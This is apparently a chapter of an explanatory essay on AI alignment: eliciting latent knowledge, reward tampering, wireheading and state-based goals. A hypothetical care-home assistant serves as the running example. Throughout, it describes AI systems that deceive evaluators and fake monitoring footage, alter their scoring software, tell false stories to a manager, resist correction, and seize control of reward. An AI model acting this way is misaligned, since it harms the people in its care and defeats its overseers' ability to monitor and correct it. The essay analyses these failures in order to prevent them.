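*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment with a tie like the one between the resident goal and the staff goal. An AI operates the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecasts and approve plans that appear to end with the diamond on its pedestal. Many plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might replace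 the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

A predictor that correctly forecasts the video after such a plan must represent the tampering somewhere, because the tampering determines what the camera shows. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can be sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

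At least two reporters would do perfectly on the simple cases. The *direct translator* finds the variables in the predictor's world model that correspond to the diamond and reports what they imply. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast video alone, and reports that. If a thief puts a convincing picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe, even though the predictor represents the theft.

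Training scores cannot distinguish a reporter that answers truthfully from a human simulator, because both give the same answers to the training questions. If the people who wrote the training answers made any mistakes, the human simulator would score better, because it would repeat them. If the AI then chose plans by asking the human simulator about them, it would again favour plans that fool people.

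Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They show that training could produce the human simulator, but they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

### Ambiguity as a theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put this argument into mathematical form. They use the name *evaluation simulator* because the evaluator need not be human. In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct, and the difference appears only with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

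They draw such situations as *causal influence diagrams*. Each node is a variable, a decision or a score, and each arrow shows what influences what. An arrow into a decision shows that the agent has that information when it decides. In a diagram for the care home, arrows run from Mrs Aldous's pain to her face and from her face to the camera file. One arrow runs from the file to the assistant's answer about her pain, and another runs from the file to the nurse's judgement of it. The answer and the judgement each have an arrow to the score. No arrow runs directly from the pain to the score, because no scorer observes the pain.

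A change in conditions, such as a looped feed, replaces the probabilities of some variables. An agent is *robustly capable* over a set of conditions if it follows a best-scoring policy in each of them. Its answer is *honest* if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, and *truthful* if that value is correct. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman, for example, can give an honest answer that isn't truthful. Under some technical conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information, so rewarding true answers looks like a sensible way to get honest ones.

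A training environment is ambiguous between two scoring rules, one intended and one unintended, if exactly the same policies are best under both in every training condition. The rules *substantially diverge* if, in some condition, every policy that is best under the unintended rule does very badly under the intended one.

Lemma 1 assumes that training might output any agent that is robustly capable over the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended rule and a substantially divergent one, such training may output an agent that pursues the unintended rule in new conditions. The proof uses an agent that is best under the unintended rule in all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also best under the intended rule throughout training, so training might output it. But the two rules diverge enough that it does very badly under the intended rule in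 at least one new condition.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable* mistakes during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, because the score depends on matching the verdict. The agency nurse's mistake is learnable because she makes it whenever Mrs Aldous goes quiet. Random typing errors don't necessarily have this effect, because the assistant can't predict them and may still score best by answering honestly.

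In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it. If training is also *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This follows from Lemma 1. Throughout training, a rule that rewards the most probable truth and a rule that rewards agreement with the evaluator have the same best policies, but they diverge wherever the evaluator would be wrong.

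### What the theorems leave possible

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on an assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. Much of the conclusion is already in this assumption. If training may output any capable agent, and the evaluation simulator is a capable agent, then training may output the evaluation simulator. The proof adds that flawless labels do not rule out the simulator. The paper's abstract omits the assumption and states that no training strategy based only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, which is more than the theorem establishes.

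Even when the labels permit both outcomes, actual training may well favor one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If honest answering is simpler to learn, training might therefore find it. The paper also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors but copied others. Theorem 5.2 gives no probability for either outcome.

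Theorem 5.1 does not require indifference, but it assumes that the agent's decision affects nothing in the environment except its score. This assumption fits an assistant that answers questions about Mrs Aldous better than one that controls her heating.

The framework also assumes that the agent and the humans share variables, so that a question about pain refers to the same thing for both. This assumption helps the developers, because an assistant with unfamiliar concepts, and perhaps no variable for pain at all, would probably be harder to train for honesty.

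### The goal of having been labelled a success

The alignment researcher Abram Demski found a rival goal that fits the training labels even better than the staff goal. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he imagines teaching an AI to build bridges by showing it successes and failures. An AI that learns to classify camera images can meet its goal with a video of a bridge. As with the smiley faces, negative examples exclude only the tricks the trainers have thought of.

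The AI could instead classify situations in its world model. A video of a bridge would then fail for the right reason, because the situation contains no bridge. But the world model also contains the trainers and their records, so the AI could take "building a bridge" to mean any situation that the trainers recorded for this system and labelled a success. This definition matches every label automatically. Negative examples can't rule it out, because any situation that the trainers label a failure is also a failure under this definition.

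The care-home figures illustrate how large this advantage can be. The *labelling goal*, under which a good day is one that the manager rated highly for this assistant, gives each actual rating a probability of 1. The resident goal gives it 0.99. Over 1,000 ordinary days, the ratings multiply the odds in favour of the labelling goal by (1/0.99)^1000, or about 23,000. The resident goal remains more probable only if the learner initially gave it more than about 23,000 times the probability of the labelling goal.

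The AI might learn to value the person anyway, since the labelling goal is a very odd thing to learn. One reader of the essay compared it to an AI learning the piano in a green room and thinking the greenness is part of playing. Sensible learners ignore many irrelevant details like this, but they do so because of their inductive bias, and the labels don't help.

Demski suggests asking people to judge imagined cases that contain no labeller. Suppose Mrs Aldous's hip has healed and she lives with her daughter on an island without cameras, nurses or ratings. People would judge that she is well. That judgement fits the resident goal but not the labelling goal, because nobody on the island has rated her day. A single case of this kind can therefore separate the two goals.

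### What a developer can do about a tie

*Labelled tampering cases* are the most direct option. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. In the care home, a technician could loop the feed without the duty nurse noticing, then record what he did. An assistant that answers with what the duty nurse would conclude would be wrong about that day.

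An assistant that simulates a better-informed person, however, might check for every trick that any human could invent, and it would then match the technician's labels throughout training. It would still fail to report tampering that relied on a fact about the cameras that no human knows. Giving the technician AI helpers would let him invent harder tricks, but the vault's predictor may learn things more easily than people can understand them, even with help. If there are plenty of these labels, they may still be enough for an assistant that cannot invent tricks beyond the technician's.

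*Imagined cases* can cover situations that no technician could stage. But the people judging them must understand them, so an AI that draws cases from its own world model has to describe them in human terms, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself. The judgements also still come from people, so the island case rules out a goal that requires an actual rating, but not a goal of being what people would call "well" if someone described the case to them. Another reader of the essay worried that an AI might learn to value whatever causes people to pick something as an example, and then make things that would overwhelm a human brain.

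*A training bias* is an attempt to break the tie without any separating cases. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the direct translator, and find a counterexample to each of these:

| Penalty on the reporter | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's world model is very large, translating it may be more complicated than imitating a person |
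| Computing time | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | If the training questions are easy, working out a person's conclusion may be quicker |
| Use of variables that the predictor computes late | The direct translator can answer before the predictor has finished the forecast video | Once a thief has fixed the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft happens |

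They thought the penalty on computing time was the most promising of the three, because a well-chosen set of difficult questions might still give the direct translator a large enough advantage.

Harris and colleagues studied a different kind of bias. They described the evaluator and its faults in every training prompt, then asked the trained model to answer for an ideal evaluator. In one test, a small language model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, disagreeing earned 1 point and agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. When the prompt after training described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine training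 runs, the model kept its habit of agreeing.

This was a fairly easy test, because the training reward favoured correcting the user whenever the stated suggestibility was below 1. In a second test, on political writing, the method raised the share of even-handed answers after training on slanted articles from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, still below the original model's 82.0 per cent before that training. In the care home, each rating could carry a note saying whether the manager had watched the feed or visited the room, and the designers could later ask the assistant for the rating that someone who misses nothing would give. However, the designers could only describe the blind spots they knew about. Since no such rater appears in the data, they also could not be sure how the assistant would interpret the request.

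*Feedback from the model's internals* falls outside the theorems, which cover only behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues list it as future work. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but calculate them differently, so a developer who could see the calculation could reward the direct translator. Researchers can already find signals inside language models that help predict whether a statement is true. But the developer first has to find the variable for Mrs Aldous's pain, probably by looking for something that rises on her bad days and falls on her good ones. A variable for what the nurse will conclude about her pain would rise and fall on the same days. To tell the two apart, the developer needs a day when the nurse is wrong and another way to find out how much pain Mrs Aldous is in.

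## Choosing what the goal is computed from

An AI that plans must compare plans by some quantity, and designers can choose that quantity rather than leave the assistant's goal entirely to the ratings. Three candidates come from the last section: whether Mrs Aldous is well (the resident goal), whether the camera file shows her well (the camera goal), and whether the staff would conclude that she is well (the staff goal). A fourth, the *reward goal*, is easier to build and is standard in reinforcement learning. The assistant predicts the scores that will arrive at its own input and favours plans that make them high.

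The resident goal is a *state-based goal*, because the assistant computes its value from the state of the world as its world model represents it. The camera and reward goals are *observation-based goals*, because their value depends on what the assistant observes or expects to observe, including any score that arrives at its input. The staff goal is a mixture. The manager's opinion is a latent variable, like Mrs Aldous's pain, but it is also evidence about her pain, and the assistant can change the opinion without changing the pain.

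| Goal | What the assistant maximises | Tampering that pays | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward goal | The scores it expects to receive | Anything that raises the scores, including altered software | The scores it receives may be higher than those the manager entered |
| Camera goal | The value that its present scoring rule gives to the footage it expects | Looped footage, mannequins, a moved camera | The footage looks good, but a visitor finds her in pain |
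| Staff goal | The verdict it expects from the manager | Looped footage, forged reports, persuasion | The manager is sincerely satisfied, but an independent doctor is not |
| Resident goal | The condition it expects Mrs Aldous to be in | None, if the world model is accurate and the goal uses the right variable | The assistant's forecast of her condition is wrong, or is about something else |

### The care-home decision in numbers

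Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting the goal is worth 10 points. Proper care takes effort that subtracts 3 points, and Mrs Aldous is then well with probability 0.9. Looping old footage subtracts only 0.5 points and always makes her look well on the feed, but she is actually well with probability 0.2, because some days are good anyway. When nobody tampers with the feed, it shows that she is well exactly when she is.

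Under the camera goal, care is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and looping the footage is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the assistant loops the footage. Under the resident goal, care is still worth 6, but looping the footage is worth only 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the assistant provides care. Both assistants may predict that Mrs Aldous will probably be in pain while the footage loops, but her pain lowers the plan's value only under the resident goal.

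Two more plans distinguish the other goals. The assistant could alter the scoring software so that every day gets top marks, at a penalty of 0.2, or tell the manager a false story that always convinces her, at a penalty of 1. Neither plan changes the feed or helps Mrs Aldous. Nobody visits her room that day, and her probability of being well is again 0.2.

| Goal | Proper care | Looped footage | Altered software | False story | Plan chosen |
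|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward goal | 6 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9 | Altered software |
| Camera goal | 6 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 1 | Looped footage |
| Staff goal | 6 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 9 | Looped footage |
| Resident goal | 6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 | Proper care |

Under the camera goal, care would be the better plan if the deduction for the effort of looping were more than 4 points. Care would also be better if a nurse uncovered the loop on more than 35 per cent of days and a discovered loop earned nothing. An assistant with the camera goal may therefore look after people very well as long as the nurses visit often.

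Under the resident goal, looping is never the best plan, because doing nothing gives the resident the same 0.2 probability of being well without any penalty. But this goal does not guarantee care either. If the treatment worked less than half the time, doing nothing would score higher than treating her.

### Altering the score and faking its input

The loop and the altered software are examples of two kinds of tampering that Tom Everitt and three colleagues distinguish in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with the function's input. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might tamper with the reward function by using this bug to set its own score. A self-driving car would be tampering with the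 input if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving.

The paper illustrates the first kind with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks. It switches to diamonds if the agent visits the square where the user stands. Two other squares let the agent set the value of rocks and of diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive makes both valuable and collects everything.

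The remedy is to score predicted futures with the agent's current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent then gains nothing by altering the software, because its current reward function still gives the resulting future a low score. That is why the altered software is worth 9.8 under the reward goal and only 1.8 under the camera goal.

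This remedy can make an agent resist correction, depending on how it plans. If the agent expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function it has by then, it has reason to keep the present one. In the paper's example, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though the present reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the other squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds, as the designers intended. A care home would probably want this second kind of planning, since the designers may later discover that their scoring rule scores sedation as comfort.

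The result also assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption fails if the manager reads the assistant's scoring rule and trusts the assistant more when the rule looks kind. The assistant may then have a reason to change the rule.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey used the term "observation-utility maximiser" for an agent that applies its present scoring rule to the actions and observations it predicts. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* credits this design with solving the "easy problem of wireheading". (Wireheading is named after rats that neglected food to press a lever wired to the pleasure centres of their brains.) Demski also describes a harder problem, which arises when the agent has to find out what people want.

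Dewey's agents can be unsure what their goal is. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, such an agent assigns probabilities to several possible goals and updates them on its history of actions and observations. It scores each possible future using the probabilities it would assign to those goals if that future came about. If the assistant does not know whether the manager wants residents to rest or to be up and about, it can see the value of asking her first. But somebody has to specify what counts as evidence of her wishes. If a forged note counted, the assistant could forge one that asked for something easy. Demski's harder problem is that any such definition of what the human likes tends to be open to manipulation.

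### The delusion box and four agents

Neither of these designs stops an assistant from looping the footage. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) illustrates the general problem with the delusion box, whose effect on a reward-maximising agent was discussed earlier. In the paper's version, each of the agent's actions includes a small program that sets how the box alters the agent's observations. Initially, this program leaves them unchanged.

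They ask which of four agents would use the box. The reward maximiser would, as before. A second agent gets credit when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the credit halves with each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps, while the shortest sequence of observations that looks like success takes three. If the agent assigns probability *P* to the box existing, using the box is worth at least *P*/2³ and reaching the goal honestly is worth at most 1/2¹⁰. The box is therefore better if *P* exceeds 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. A third agent gets credit for predicting its next observation, so it would set the box to produce monotonous observations.

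Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, does not use the box constantly. It gains from observations that rule out possible environments, and observations it has programmed the box to return rule out very little. This is only partly reassuring, because a knowledge-seeking assistant might learn a great deal about Mrs Aldous's hip without ever treating it.

Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments but don't present them as theorems. They also point out a practical difference between the agents. An agent that seeks good-looking observations has to overwrite what it sees, which partly blinds it, while the reward maximiser can change the reward and leave the rest of its input alone. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that an agent that shares a camera with its reward function may avoid covering the lens because it needs to see. But the care-home assistant could keep the genuine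 feed for itself and send the loop only to whatever computes its score.

Observation-based goals could still work in principle. A scoring rule can use the whole history of actions as well as observations, so it could give no credit for any day on which the assistant ran the command that loops the footage. Everitt and colleagues show that whenever a fixed way of acting reliably does the job, some rule of this kind avoids the problem by withholding reward as soon as the agent departs from that way of acting. However, anyone who could write such a rule could usually program the behaviour directly, without needing a reward.

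### Scoring the evaluator's verdict

The advantage of the staff goal is that the manager would reject a loop as soon as she heard about it, whereas a scoring rule applied to footage doesn't account for loops unless someone thought of them. But under the staff goal, the loop is worth 9.5 because she doesn't know about it, and she can't reject it if she never hears about it.

In a better version, the assistant asks for the manager's verdict on each proposed action before taking it. Demski calls this an approval-directed agent, because it looks for individual actions that a person would approve of and does not plan to increase its total approval. She would presumably refuse a proposal to "play last Tuesday's footage in place of the live feed".

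Demski mainly worries about whether the assistant's learned model of the manager's judgement deserves trust, and whether an agent that never plans ahead for approval can compete with agents that do plan ahead. The design also faces the problem from the vault thought experiment, that people approve plans they do not understand. The manager can easily judge the footage proposal, but a change to six residents' medication might look harmless to her and leave all six too drowsy to complain.

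Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways of using people's feedback that give the agent less reason to manipulate it. In one, the agent optimises the reward function that people would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless routine. In the care home, the assistant might pursue the goal the manager would have set after a month in which it had only run the heating. Nothing it says to her now changes that goal, so flattery is pointless. But the assistant may also ignore a genuine correction, such as a change the manager makes to the goal because of an accident that would not have happened under the routine.

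The other approach treats the intended goal as a latent variable and everything people say or do as evidence about it. On the grid with the rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes straight to the user to find out what the user wants, and ignores sources it knows to be unreliable. It has no incentive to corrupt the evidence, because bad evidence only makes it worse at pursuing the goal, but it does have an incentive to get more evidence, possibly by unpleasant means such as interrogating the user. The agent never observes the intended goal directly, so it cannot learn from its data how people's words relate to that goal. The designers have to supply that relation, and they may get it wrong.

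### Scoring the modelled state

Hibbard, who had once proposed rewarding machines for human smiles, argued for state-based goals in *Model-based Utility Functions*. For example, he can't see or hear his dogs, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of the dogs, since he is not observing them. Watching a film on television changes what he observes, but it updates his model of a make-believe world and doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs.

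His proposal has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then computes its utility from the model by weighting the value of each possible hidden state by that state's probability, given everything the agent has done and seen. An assistant that has looped the footage has a file showing a comfortable woman, but it also has a record of its own command, so it still gives Mrs Aldous only a 0.2 probability of being well. If the calculation used the footage alone, that probability would go up.

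Hibbard demonstrates the idea with two toy worlds. In one, three hidden on-off variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one breaks the pattern 1 per cent of the time. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the right model will not do this, because its guesses would get worse. In the other world, the agent has to predict a visible variable that takes a random new value on one step in four. It is right 87.5 per cent of the time if it watches the variable, but only half the time if it permanently overwrites its observations.

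In both examples, the agent's actions cannot affect the hidden variables, so the examples show that the agent will keep observing its environment, but not that it would do three points' worth of work to help anyone. Hibbard also admits that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would lose nothing by blinding itself. A care home is safer in this respect because the loop does nothing for Mrs Aldous, which gives an agent with the resident goal a second reason to reject it.

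The design needs a way to connect the goal to the learned model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in its model that matches "John Smith", perhaps using his name, address and photographs, and something that matches his health. If the description matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. The description may also match the wrong thing. A later section covers how to find the right variable.

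The model must also be reasonably accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts this requirement because an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply, but it concerns mistaken belief, so it does not help an assistant whose model is excellent but whose goal is computed from the variable for the nurse's report.

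Everitt and colleagues add that a goal computed from a model's internal variables can go wrong when the model changes. One model might store 90 per cent confidence that Mrs Aldous is well as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule that reads the first number would then score her as probably unwell after the update, although nothing had happened to her. Demski proposes relearning the goal from the original examples whenever the model changes. This keeps the goal matched to the model, but the assistant could still learn his labelling goal. Everitt and colleagues also note that training a model only to predict observations does not push it to represent something that no possible observation would reveal. If Mrs Aldous hid her pain so well that it never affected what any camera or nurse recorded, the assistant might have no variable for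 it.

The designers must decide which model evaluates the future. Suppose the assistant can loop the footage and then delete its own record of having done so, which reduces the plan's value by 0.6. Tomorrow it will believe that Mrs Aldous is well. The plan is worth 9.4, more than care, if the goal is to have that belief tomorrow, but 1.4 if the assistant uses today's model to predict her condition tomorrow. A goal that looks state-based can therefore turn into a goal about the assistant's own beliefs, with much the same weakness as the camera goal.

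Everitt and colleagues recommend using the present model and planning in a way that ignores later changes to it. They argue that the agent then has no incentive to influence its future beliefs, if the scoring rule stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But the scoring rule must interpret the model's beliefs correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the rule misinterprets.

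### Will an advanced agent intervene in its reward?

Designers could let the assistant learn a state-based goal from its rewards instead of writing the goal down, so that it treats each five as a clue to what the manager cares about. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this is dangerous in a sufficiently advanced agent. When people send a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. An agent that reaches this conclusion has a reason to take control of the reward.

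In the care-home example, suppose the assistant begins 99 per cent confident that what matters is the residents' condition, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the idea that what matters is the arrival of a five. Ordinary days don't change these odds. One evening, when Mrs Aldous is in pain, the assistant alters the software so that a five arrives anyway. Under the last section's error rates, that five has a probability of 0.99 if the arrival idea is right and 0.01 if the other is. The odds in favour of the arrival idea rise from 1:99 to even, and a second such evening raises them to 99:1. In the earlier table, altering the software becomes better than care once the probability of the arrival idea exceeds 0.525.

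The assistant probably gives up a day of proper care to perform the experiment. It loses 4.2 points (6 for care minus 1.8) if the residents are what matters, but gains 3.8 points every evening from then on if the fives are what matters. With a starting probability of 1 per cent that the fives are what matters, the experiment is worthwhile if the assistant expects to serve for more than about 110 evenings. With a starting probability of one in a million, it would have to expect to serve for some 3,000 years.

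So the conclusion depends heavily on which of the two ideas the agent initially favours, and how strongly. Cohen and colleagues present it as following from a few assumptions, and the illustration suggests what several of these have to be. The agent must think of the arrival idea, have no strong bias against it, and be able to test it without giving up much. It must also have some possible action that would seize the reward. People will presumably try to stop it, and one of the paper's assumptions, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* summarises it, is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less able opponent at any game that can be won. This assumption is very plausible in chess, but it is harder to assess when the opponents can switch the agent off before it becomes advanced.

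If all of this holds, the consequences could be much worse than false ratings. Cohen and his co-authors wrote in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. An agent that controls its reward still has reason to make that control more secure, and people are the most likely to take it away.

One reply is that an agent can't learn what is good from a reward it arranged itself. The calculation above treats every five as conclusive evidence of what is good. But an assistant that remembers altering the software would expect a five that evening whichever idea was true, so getting one wouldn't help it decide between them. An agent that treats feedback as evidence about a latent goal should reason this way. The reply is a good one, but it requires the designers to build in the right account of when a reward is evidence.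 The paper discusses several possible remedies and raises concerns about all of them. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from the person's behaviour. The others are to have the agent consider only the near future, imitate people, avoid risk, or choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one.

A more basic objection is that training an agent on reward need not make it want reward. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection and whether a comparison with evolution removes the worry. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet many people use contraception without feeling conflicted. Likewise, training might use fives to shape the assistant's habits without giving it any interest in fives. Turner's remark about his own brain's reward system supports this view.

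This objection shows that training a system with reward does not guarantee that it will have the reward goal. The argument still applies to an agent that plans by working out what its rewards stand for, so a designer who builds such an agent on purpose cannot use the objection as a defence. It is unclear which of the four goals, if any, describes what a trained network does.

### A trial with a false witness

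*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a November preprint, uses a small simulation to compare goals based on reports with goals based on states. It responds to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI systems should have something like maternal instincts. In the simulation, a few people become thirsty and ask for water. The learner must serve each request within two steps, but it also earns reward from a task of its own. Clean water brings relief. A request that is not served in time counts as a lapse, and giving anyone poisoned water counts as a poisoning.

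Each learner rates how acceptable each action is for the person it affects, on a scale from 0 to 1. If any actions score 0.5 or more, the learner must choose from those, and it picks the one that best serves its own purposes. One learner bases its ratings on reported outcomes, while another bases them on changes in the affected person's state, using a fixed list of what counts as harm.

After training, Balogh gives both learners a new action, "hide". It earns as much reward as the quick version of the learner's own task, does nothing for the thirsty person, and falsifies what an observer sees. In one variant, the report always reads "fine" while the thirsty person's state remains visible. In the other, the thirsty person disappears from view one step before the deadline, so nobody sees the lapse that follows.

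| | Learner rated by reports | Learner rated by the recipient's state |
|---|---|---|
| Rating it gives to hiding that forfeits a request | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Real harm per step | 0.264 | 0.012 |
| Reported harm per step | 0.000 | Not the basis of its ratings |
| Hiding where it causes harm | Someone is waiting on about half the steps | Never |

The harm figures are discounted rates of harmful events, averaged over five runs, and they count a poisoning and a lapse equally. About 0.012 per step is unavoidable in this world because some situations begin too late for anyone to help. The learner rated by reports therefore caused 22 times the unavoidable harm, even though its record was perfect. In the variant where the person disappears, 0.240 of its real harm came from lapses that nobody observed.

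The state-based learner rated hiding as harmful after a single example, though nobody had told it not to hide, because its list of harms counts a request that vanishes without relief as a lapse. It still hid where this hurt no one. Balogh had expected the order of events to matter, since a learner with settled ratings might not go wrong if hiding became available later. But the learner rated by reports went wrong whether hiding was available from the start or only after training.

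Balogh attributes the result to the choice between reports and states, but the two learners also use different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that choice. The learner rated by reports learns its ratings from labels. The state-based learner computes its ratings from a table and a model of the ordinary actions that it received in advance, and it has to learn only the effects of hiding. A fairer test would give both learners the same model and algorithm and change only what they score. The harm done by the learner rated by reports is still good evidence that a false report can corrupt a goal computed from reports, because that conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison.

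The preprint is weaker evidence that a state-based goal would protect a real person, because it has a single author and studies a world with a handful of people and a few possible actions. The program supplies the recipient's state and the list of harms, so the learner never has to detect thirst from a camera file. The care-home designers would have to solve that problem themselves, and it is probably most of the difficulty.

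Other trials in the preprint show that the goal must also cover later states. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, a learner that spends one step on its own task harms nobody immediately, but then has too little time to replace the water and serve it. A safeguard that checked only for immediate harm allowed avoidable lapses from 18 of 162 starting situations, while one that looked ahead allowed none. In the care home, a goal that covered only how Mrs Aldous feels this evening would favour painkillers over a hip operation.

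Balogh also describes tampering that would defeat the state-based learner. Hiding falsifies the observation of a request but cannot produce a false observation of relief. If the learner could fake that observation too, checking its list of harms would reveal nothing wrong. Balogh suggests that the recipient's thanks would then have to confirm the relief. But thanks are also evidence, and a learner that can fake someone drinking a glass of water may be able to fake a thank-you too.

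## Deciding which cause of the data is the person

Balogh's program supplied the thirsty person's state directly, but the care-home designers have to specify which state their goal is about. Mrs Aldous's pain is a cause of the camera file, but the pain has earlier causes: a worn hip, a fall last winter from which the hip never fully recovered, and the joints she inherited from her parents. The nurse's report was also shaped by the nurse's training, including whoever taught her what to write down.

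In the cases of the looped footage and the sedated face, the value pointer stops too close to the data. A pointer can also go too far back among the data's causes. An assistant whose goal attached to Mrs Aldous's hip would press for an operation she does not want, and would count her as fine when her hip was sound but she had a migraine. If the goal attached to the nurse's training, the assistant would arrange more training for nurses. If it attached to Mrs Aldous's parents, who are dead, the assistant could not help anyone.

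### Why the frog's perception is about the fly

Philosophers have long discussed the same question about animals and people. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. When a fly passes, light reflected from it forms a pattern on the frog's retina, which activates certain cells in the frog's brain. Most people would say that this activity represents the fly. But the retinal pattern also caused the activity, and more directly. The *distality problem* is to explain why the activity is about the fly and not the pattern.

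The simplest theory, that a mental state represents whatever causes it, cannot single out the person, because every link in the causal chain is a cause. It also leaves no room for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees crumpled paper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, the observer's mental state represents crumpled paper as well as cats, so the observer was right. An assistant that takes a mannequin for a resident would likewise make no error.

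In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson separates the distality problem from the "vertical" problem of which property a state represents an object as having. In the vertical problem, philosophers dispute whether a toad sees a worm as food, as a worm or as a small elongated thing, but they already agree that it sees the worm. The designers have to get both the object and the property right. In the care home, a goal about the camera file has the wrong object, and a goal about Mrs Aldous's relaxed face has the right object but the wrong property.

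These theories are about what a state represents, while the designers want to know what a goal is attached to. The theories bear on the designers' question when the assistant computes its goal from a variable in its world model, because the goal is then attached to whatever that variable represents. Suppose the designers have found a variable that rises on Mrs Aldous's bad days, and call it the pain variable. If it actually represents the camera file, a goal computed from it is attached to the camera file and not to her pain.

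### Several routes to one source

The philosopher Fred Dretske used the example of ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them align with the earth's magnetic field, which steers them down into oxygen-free mud. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. This counts as a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, because if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they worked correctly. Dretske concluded that a creature with only one way of detecting something gives no clear case of error.

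Dretske's solution requires at least two ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose the sight of a snake and the sound of a snake each produce the same internal state. Either one can produce the state without the other, so the state is about neither, and the obvious remaining candidate is the snake. In the care home, a grimace on camera, a groan on the microphone and a report of discomfort might each raise the pain variable. By the same reasoning, the variable is then about their common cause, Mrs Aldous's pain.

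One could still insist that the variable represents a list, "grimace or groan or bad report", since something on the list is always present. Dretske replied that an animal that keeps learning has no fixed list. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound and may later learn their smell. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, and the list is then complete. This may sound like a quibble about rats, but developers often freeze an AI's parameters when training ends. (The AI may still pick up new signs in use, for instance if a nurse mentions that Mrs Aldous hums when she is in pain.)

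Garson thinks Dretske conceded too much. On Garson's account, the learning mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signs it comes to use, so the state never represents any particular list of signs. That is plausible for the rat, because learning a useless sign may get it bitten. But the assistant learns whichever signs help it get good ratings, and some of these may be signs of the manager's mood.

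### The common-cause rule in numbers

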